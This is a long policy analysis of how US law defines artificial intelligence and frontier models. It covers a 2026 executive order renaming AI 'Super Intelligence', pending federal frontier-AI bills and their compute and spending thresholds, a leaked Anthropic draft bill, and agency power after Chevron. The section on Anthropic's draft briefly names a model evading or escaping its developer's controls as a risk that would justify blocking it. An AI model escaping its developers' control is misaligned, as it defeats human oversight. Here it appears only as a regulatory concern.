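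- The EU's "general-purpose AI" covers models with many possible uses.

Many federal bills use the 2018 definition of AI, the 2020 definition, or both. The 2019 bill's approach has held up best in one respect, because its drafters did not need to update it for chatbots.

### What an amendment to section 9401 would change

Executive orders under both Biden and Trump have used the definition in section 9401(3). For example, the January 2025 order on AI policy, as reproduced on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, defines AI only as having "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, also cites the section. Congress could therefore change what "AI" means in other texts, without reviewing them, by amending this one paragraph.

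NIST's own duties are a good example. The 2020 act requires the agency to develop a voluntary risk framework for trustworthy AI systems and update it periodically. Suppose Congress amended the definition in one of these ways:

| Amendment to section 9401(3) | Effect on NIST's duty |
|---|---|
| Replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and keep the rest | The duty still refers to "artificial intelligence", which the act no longer defines, unless Congress changes that wording too |
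| Adopt the OECD's 2023 wording | The duty more clearly covers programs that write text or make images |
| Cover only systems that outperform the best human experts in nearly every field | The duty no longer covers hiring software, medical devices or ordinary chatbots |

A court could easily fix the first problem by treating the two terms as the same. The last amendment would do real damage because Congress would no longer require NIST to keep the framework up to date, although NIST could still choose to work on ordinary AI. Texas relies on NIST's documents for its legal defence but would have no say in the change.

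The effect on other laws that cite the section is less certain. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court described a presumption that a statute referring to a general subject follows later changes in the law, while one citing a particular section adopts that section's text as it stood when the statute was enacted. Under that presumption, a citation of section 9401(3) would not include later amendments, even though it appears to. Congress can avoid the presumption by writing "as amended", and judges may find other signs that it meant to include later changes.

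Bills that Congress passes after an amendment would use the new definition. "AI" could then have different meanings in two statutes that cite the definition in identical words, depending on when Congress passed them.

### The order of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log kept by the small tracking site Inside the Suits, reports that agencies must also "not acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies.

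The order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. It defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever section 9401(3) already covers, so for now the term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in the statute. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, since federal documents will use "SI" while statutes, state laws and most contracts still use "AI".

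This could confuse a company that sells to the government. Suppose an agency asks a payroll firm on a form whether its product uses Super Intelligence, and the product has a small model that flags odd expense claims. An engineer who knows the term from research would answer no, but under the order's definition the correct answer is yes.

The order's stated reason for the new name is that the most advanced systems now go well beyond copying or automating particular parts of human thinking, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000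 votes went to "super". The order cites no other consultation.

The complaint about "artificial", a label that John McCarthy chose in 1955 for a research workshop, has some merit. But it applies better to the 2018 definition, which includes systems that "think or act like a human", than to section 9401(3), which doesn't mention human thinking. An argument about frontier systems also can't justify giving the same name to a spam filter.

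### How agencies have used the term

The order set no date for agencies to switch, so an agency that still writes "AI" on its website hasn't necessarily disobeyed it. On the day of the signing, the menu above the White House's own *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order still read "Lead the World in AI".

Inside the Suits checked AI.gov, the administration's AI site, on 2 October and found 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". The fact sheet applied the new name retroactively, attributing "SI policies" to the previous administration, but it didn't change the title of "America's AI Action Plan".

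Other agencies mix the terms. Giella found that a State Department page on supply chains uses "Super Intelligence" for its subject and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. NIST announced that it is updating its communications to include "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

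The order has no force outside the executive branch. Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", but some business leaders adopted the new name anyway. The day after the signing, Michael Dell, who runs the computer maker Dell, titled a product post "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Companies have an obvious reason to like the federal definition, because nearly any software that learns from data counts as super intelligence under it.

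In late November Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the term "mandatory". Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the commission could do this. The SEC has power over what companies tell investors, but its rules on prospectuses exist largely to stop companies from misleading buyers. A maker of spam filters that advertised "Super Intelligence" in its prospectus might mislead them.

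### The proposed definition

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence. In the proposal, he also had to consider changing the statutory definition of AI and recommend any further executive action.

Neither the White House nor Congress appears to have published a proposal by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the proposal goes to the president first, and the administration could keep it private while it looks for a sponsor in Congress.

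Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council, which covered economic growth, model testing and the case against new international bodies. The speech gives some idea of the administration's policy but very little of how it would define terms. Wiley lists the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind NIST's standards work among those the proposal could affect.

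The safest proposal would change only the name, replacing "artificial intelligence" wherever it appears in federal law. This would require a lot of drafting without changing the law's effect. Changing the definition to match the new name would narrow it and reduce NIST's duties, as in the example above.

### A ban on superintelligence

Researchers and AI companies use "superintelligence", normally one word, to mean an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Such an intellect doesn't clearly exist yet. It corresponds to the top of DeepMind's scale, whereas the order's "Super Intelligence" covers systems starting near the bottom.

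| System | Superintelligence in research? | "Super Intelligence" under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learned from old emails | No | Yes |
| Program that ranks job applicants | No | Yes |
| System that outperforms the best experts in virtually every field | Yes | Yes |

Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as a line drawn at one type of AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet department would police the industry.

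Suppose Congress had already written the order's broad meaning into section 9401(3), and then considered a ban. The result would depend on how the drafters defined the word:

| Wording of the ban | Spam filter | System that outperforms the best experts |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence", with a definition based on capability in the bill itself | Lawful | Banned |
| "Super Intelligence", as section 9401(3) defines it | Banned | Banned |
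| "Superintelligence", with no definition | Probably lawful | Probably banned, but open to challenge |

A bill with its own definition would be safe, because that definition governs within the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators proposed, has one based on capability. The risk is that drafters will cite section 9401(3) out of habit, as they often have, or assume that everyone knows what the word means.

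If the bill left the word undefined, a judge would surely conclude that Congress hadn't meant to outlaw spam filters. But a company that had built a dangerous system could argue that the ban was too vague to enforce, since the government's own definition covered almost everything. Before the bill passed, opponents could also propose an amendment adopting that definition to make the ban unworkable.

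Courts may be more likely to read "Super Intelligence" literally in milder laws than in bans, because the results would look less absurd. If Congress required developers to register any "Super Intelligence" with the Commerce Department, thousands of small software companies might have to register. A clause that overrode state laws on "Super Intelligence" could remove state rules on hiring software, even if its sponsors had been thinking only of frontier models.

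Representative Ted Lieu of California has promised that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for frontier models that are near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". If Congress does that while agencies follow the order, "SI" will mean one thing in new statutes and another in the documents of the agencies that apply them.

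## The federal bills of 2026 and who could change their definitions

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026. It had three major proposals before it, and Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a fourth text of its own. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since published a revised version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of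 the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Three tiers of developer

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same line as California, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. It then sorts the developers above the line by money. The sums cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies:

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
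|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

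The spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test does not. For example, a developer with $200 million in annual revenue that spends $3 billion a year on AI would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but it would fall below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the draft Great American AI Act, also used the $500 million threshold, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

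But a company has to meet both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties. This is strange, because a company can lose control of a model in testing long before it has any customers.

Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework, much as in California. The July bill improves on the state laws in two ways. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The organisation that assesses a very large developer would also judge whether the framework is good enough, whereas the yearly auditor only checks whether the company follows it. An assessor could therefore object if Northlight, the invented company from the discussion of state laws, let its own safety team replace the outside laboratory.

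The assessor would apply a very broad standard, though, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about how much drug discovery would have to speed up to justify a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic.

### A threshold that only goes up

Section 3(f) of the July bill lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold and the dollar amounts by regulation, but not lower them.

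The same section instructs the under secretary to choose levels that "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. The under secretary must also take account of better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, when the first scheduled review is due. The under secretary could publish a finding about this problem but could not change the threshold to fix it.

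A hypothetical company, Larkmoor, trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

| Larkmoor's situation | Status under the July bill | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| It has no bigger model | Not a frontier developer | No duties under the bill |
| It also has a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | A frontier developer, but the pathogen model is not a frontier model | Any framework Larkmoor must publish need not cover the pathogen model |
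| It adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to the pathogen model | The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so this is a frontier model | Reports on the model and on incidents, plus a framework if Larkmoor meets the money tests |

The line also limits what the government can do in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. In the first two rows of the table, the Secretary could not use this power, however strong the evidence about the pathogen, and would have to find another law that applied.

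This is probably the bill's worst use of the number, and an unnecessary one.

Routine duties need a threshold that a company can check before training, but an emergency order applies to a particular model after somebody has found it dangerous. Congress could therefore extend the emergency power to any AI model without adding routine duties for small developers.

The one-way rule is defensible elsewhere. Inflation will make the dollar amounts too low over time, so a power to raise them may be enough. For compute, the rule means small companies can be sure that an official can't bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. It also lets the government remove ordinary models from the category as 10^26 operations becomes routine. However, only Congress can respond when dangerous abilities reach smaller models.

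The bill oddly requires a wait of at least 180 days before a change to a threshold takes effect. That would give companies time to prepare for new duties, but an increase only removes duties. The bill also doesn't make clear whether the under secretary could reverse an increase. If the under secretary raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 and regretted it, the obvious remedy would be to repeal the regulation. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but a company exempted by the increase could argue that section 3(f) permits only increases.

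### What the revised version changed

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), neither the revised bill nor the other two proposals override stronger state laws.

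This partly makes up for the one-way threshold, assuming the revision kept it. Even if a federal official can't lower the federal threshold, California can lower its own to cover Larkmoor's pathogen model. Under the July version, the state would have had to argue that a model below 10^26 operations wasn't "frontier AI" and so was outside the federal ban.

The change also answers the main complaint about the bill's predecessor. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it harmful on balance because of its sweeping limits on state law. But with the change, companies may have to follow several definitions at once. The revision may also hurt the bill politically, since Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

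Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked Congress for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies" in a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

### Approval, inspection and the value of staying outside

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who examines a model and what it must satisfy:

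| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models or precautions | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No general approval needed | No general approval needed | The government must approve the model | The model must meet federal safety standards |
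| State laws | No new state duties on the same subjects | Stronger laws allowed | Stronger laws allowed | Stronger laws allowed |

The MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI began with a limited preview of a new model at the government's request. The Center also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. No statute specified which models needed this approval, so a developer was covered if officials asked it to wait.

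A licensing law would have to replace that discretion with a definition. A developer that kept a model just below the definition's threshold could then release it months before a rival, a much larger benefit than avoiding paperwork in California.

The SAFE AI Act applies the strictest duties, and its standards would be the easiest to update, because the government would write them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes". The three sponsors, one of them a Republican, released the outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for comments.

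Under the draft, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth needs an accepted way to measure it, and the dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress suggests there isn't one yet. A regulator might therefore prefer to limit inputs such as training compute, which it can count. Legislators have used training compute to decide which companies are covered, and the regulator would then also be using it to limit how fast those companies develop AI.

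Giving an agency this much power makes its independence more important. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. An administration can use regulation to loosen a standard as well as tighten it. The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the official who could raise its thresholds. One critique on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

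The SAFE AI draft would also take effect slowly. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the compute used to train leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will be about 11 times as large by then.

### Anthropic writes a bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was meant as law from the start, unlike SAE's levels or OpenAI's charter, and if enacted it would apply to Anthropic.

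The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

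The figures match California's and the FRONTIER Act's. The list of causes looks narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as did the first weapons threshold in Anthropic's own 2025 safety policy. If Politico's summary of the list is complete, a model that helped someone make nerve gas could reach a threshold in the company's policy without giving the government grounds to block it, unless the harm also involved one of the listed causes.

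The two texts also differ on whether the government needs a court's approval before it acts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue an order, and the developer can then demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to convince a court, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Going to court could delay action by a few days, which would rarely matter for a product defect but might matter for a model that had already escaped its developer's control.

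Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay them, provided that the payment didn't depend on the results. A developer could still switch to a more lenient evaluator the next year, and the same freedom to switch was a large part of the trouble with credit ratings.

Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, worried instead that the bill would cover startups. Both objections could be right, since a law can cover too many companies and still require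 too little of the biggest ones.

Anthropic replied that the draft set out "sensible policies" the company had been advocating openly since June. It also told The Next Web that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Companies routinely send legislators suggested text, and Congress can rewrite or ignore it, but legislators need to notice what a company's definition leaves out.

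The worry about startups applies to other bills as well. Suppose a ten-person company downloads an open model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it on legal documents for $5,000. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run, so the result is a frontier model. It is unclear whether the startup "trained" it, because fine-tuning is a kind of training but the startup itself used far fewer than 10^26 operations. If fine-tuning counts, the startup would have to publish reports and watch for serious incidents, although its revenue would keep it out of the higher tiers. A sentence in the definition could settle this.

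### Ways to keep a definition current

The most direct remedy is to define the category by what models can do and have an agency keep the tests up to date. Congress might write:

> A frontier model is a general-purpose model that the Secretary finds, under tests set by regulation, could materially help cause a catastrophe.

This would cover Larkmoor's pathogen model however little compute was used to train it. It would also leave developers unsure whether their models were covered until testing was finished. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by keeping a compute threshold for routine duties and letting the agency add particular models below it, which is roughly what the European Commission can do.

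Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They suggested that a developer's total spending on AI research and development could trigger regulation. Much of the risk comes from a company's whole programme, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and the techniques it applies after the main training run, and a count of operations for one model captures little of this.

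A few invented companies show what would change:

| Company | Covered by a line of 10^26 operations? | Covered by a line of $1 billion in AI spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that spends $4 billion but keeps every model at 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Startup that spends $30 million on a small, dangerous biology model | No | No |
| Retailer that spends $2 billion on product recommendations and warehouse software | No | Yes |

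A spending trigger works much better for the first company, because a developer can't avoid it by training smaller models. It is too broad for the retailer, which would need an exemption, and doesn't cover the startup. Companies could also use accounting choices to stay below the trigger. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting affiliates' spending, and by counting spending whether a company records it as an expense or as an investment.

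The FRONTIER Act uses company-based tests only to rank developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it would still not cover the first company in the table. Congress could also cover companies based on their spending, perhaps only if they develop general-purpose models. The government could then reach dangerous small developers only through an emergency power, which would first require evidence about a particular model.

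Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act think its private assessors make it adaptable enough. The think tank FAI praises the bill for licensing assessors "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verifiers, argues for a "competitive market" of them.

The bill requires applicants for a licence to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology. A licensed assessor can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete or if models it approved turn out to be too risky. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether assessors were still independent of the industry. These are better safeguards than regulators placed on the rating agencies in 1975. But competition among assessors can reward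 leniency as well as skill. Assessors can update their methods, but they can't extend the law to developers below its thresholds.

Scheduled reviews are the easiest remedy to pass because they don't commit anyone to a particular result. The FRONTIER Act requires one at least every two years, and the state laws have their own. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would rise 25-fold between federal reviews held two years apart. Congress could put more pressure on itself by making the definition expire after, say, three years unless it votes to renew or replace it. That might produce a better definition, but it might also leave the country without one if Congress were deadlocked at the deadline.

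### What an agency may do after *Chevron*

An agency can update a definition only as far as Congress allows. For forty years under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the agency could change its reading as technology changed without going back to Congress.

The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, but they don't have to accept its answer. But if Congress gives an agency the power to define a term, a court should respect that choice and check that the agency has stayed within its authority and acted reasonably.

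The exact wording of a bill therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the Commerce Department wants to cover Larkmoor's model, at 6 × 10^25 operations:

| What the statute covers | Likely result in court |
|---|---|
| Models trained with "more than 10^26 operations" | The department loses, as it would have under *Chevron*, because the number isn't ambiguous |
| "Highly capable" general-purpose models | The judge decides what "highly capable" means, and may disagree with the department |
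| Models that the Secretary designates by regulation because they could help cause a catastrophe | The department probably wins if it follows the procedure and explains its evidence |

The FRONTIER Act explicitly allows regulations to raise thresholds, so a regulation that raised one would be fairly safe from this sort of challenge. A regulation that lowered one would be almost impossible to defend, since a judge would ask why Congress had mentioned only increases. The outcome is less certain for the startup that fine-tunes an open model. The bill lets the under secretary set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, but not for who has "trained" a model. The under secretary could publish an opinion on who has trained a model, but a judge could reject it.

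A broad grant of power may not be enough either. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. A regulation that delayed every leading AI product could well need such authorisation. If Congress wants approval before release, or limits on the growth of capabilities, it should say so in the statute rather than rely on an agency's general power to promote safety.

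An agency with clear authority to change a definition must still go through the slow process of proposing the change and taking public comment, and companies can sue over the result. Suppose the department learned in January 2028 that models at a tenth of the threshold could now help make a pathogen. If it had the power to lower the threshold, a fairly quick rulemaking might take a year, and a 180-day wait like the one in the FRONTIER Act would delay the new threshold until the middle of 2029.

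An agency can skip advance comments if it has "good cause", for instance in an emergency, but courts tend to read that exception narrowly. Congress could speed up the process by letting the department designate a named model immediately and take comments afterwards. The designation would lapse after a few months unless the department confirmed it. The developer would have a specific decision to challenge, and the department wouldn't have to rewrite the definition for everyone before acting on one dangerous model.
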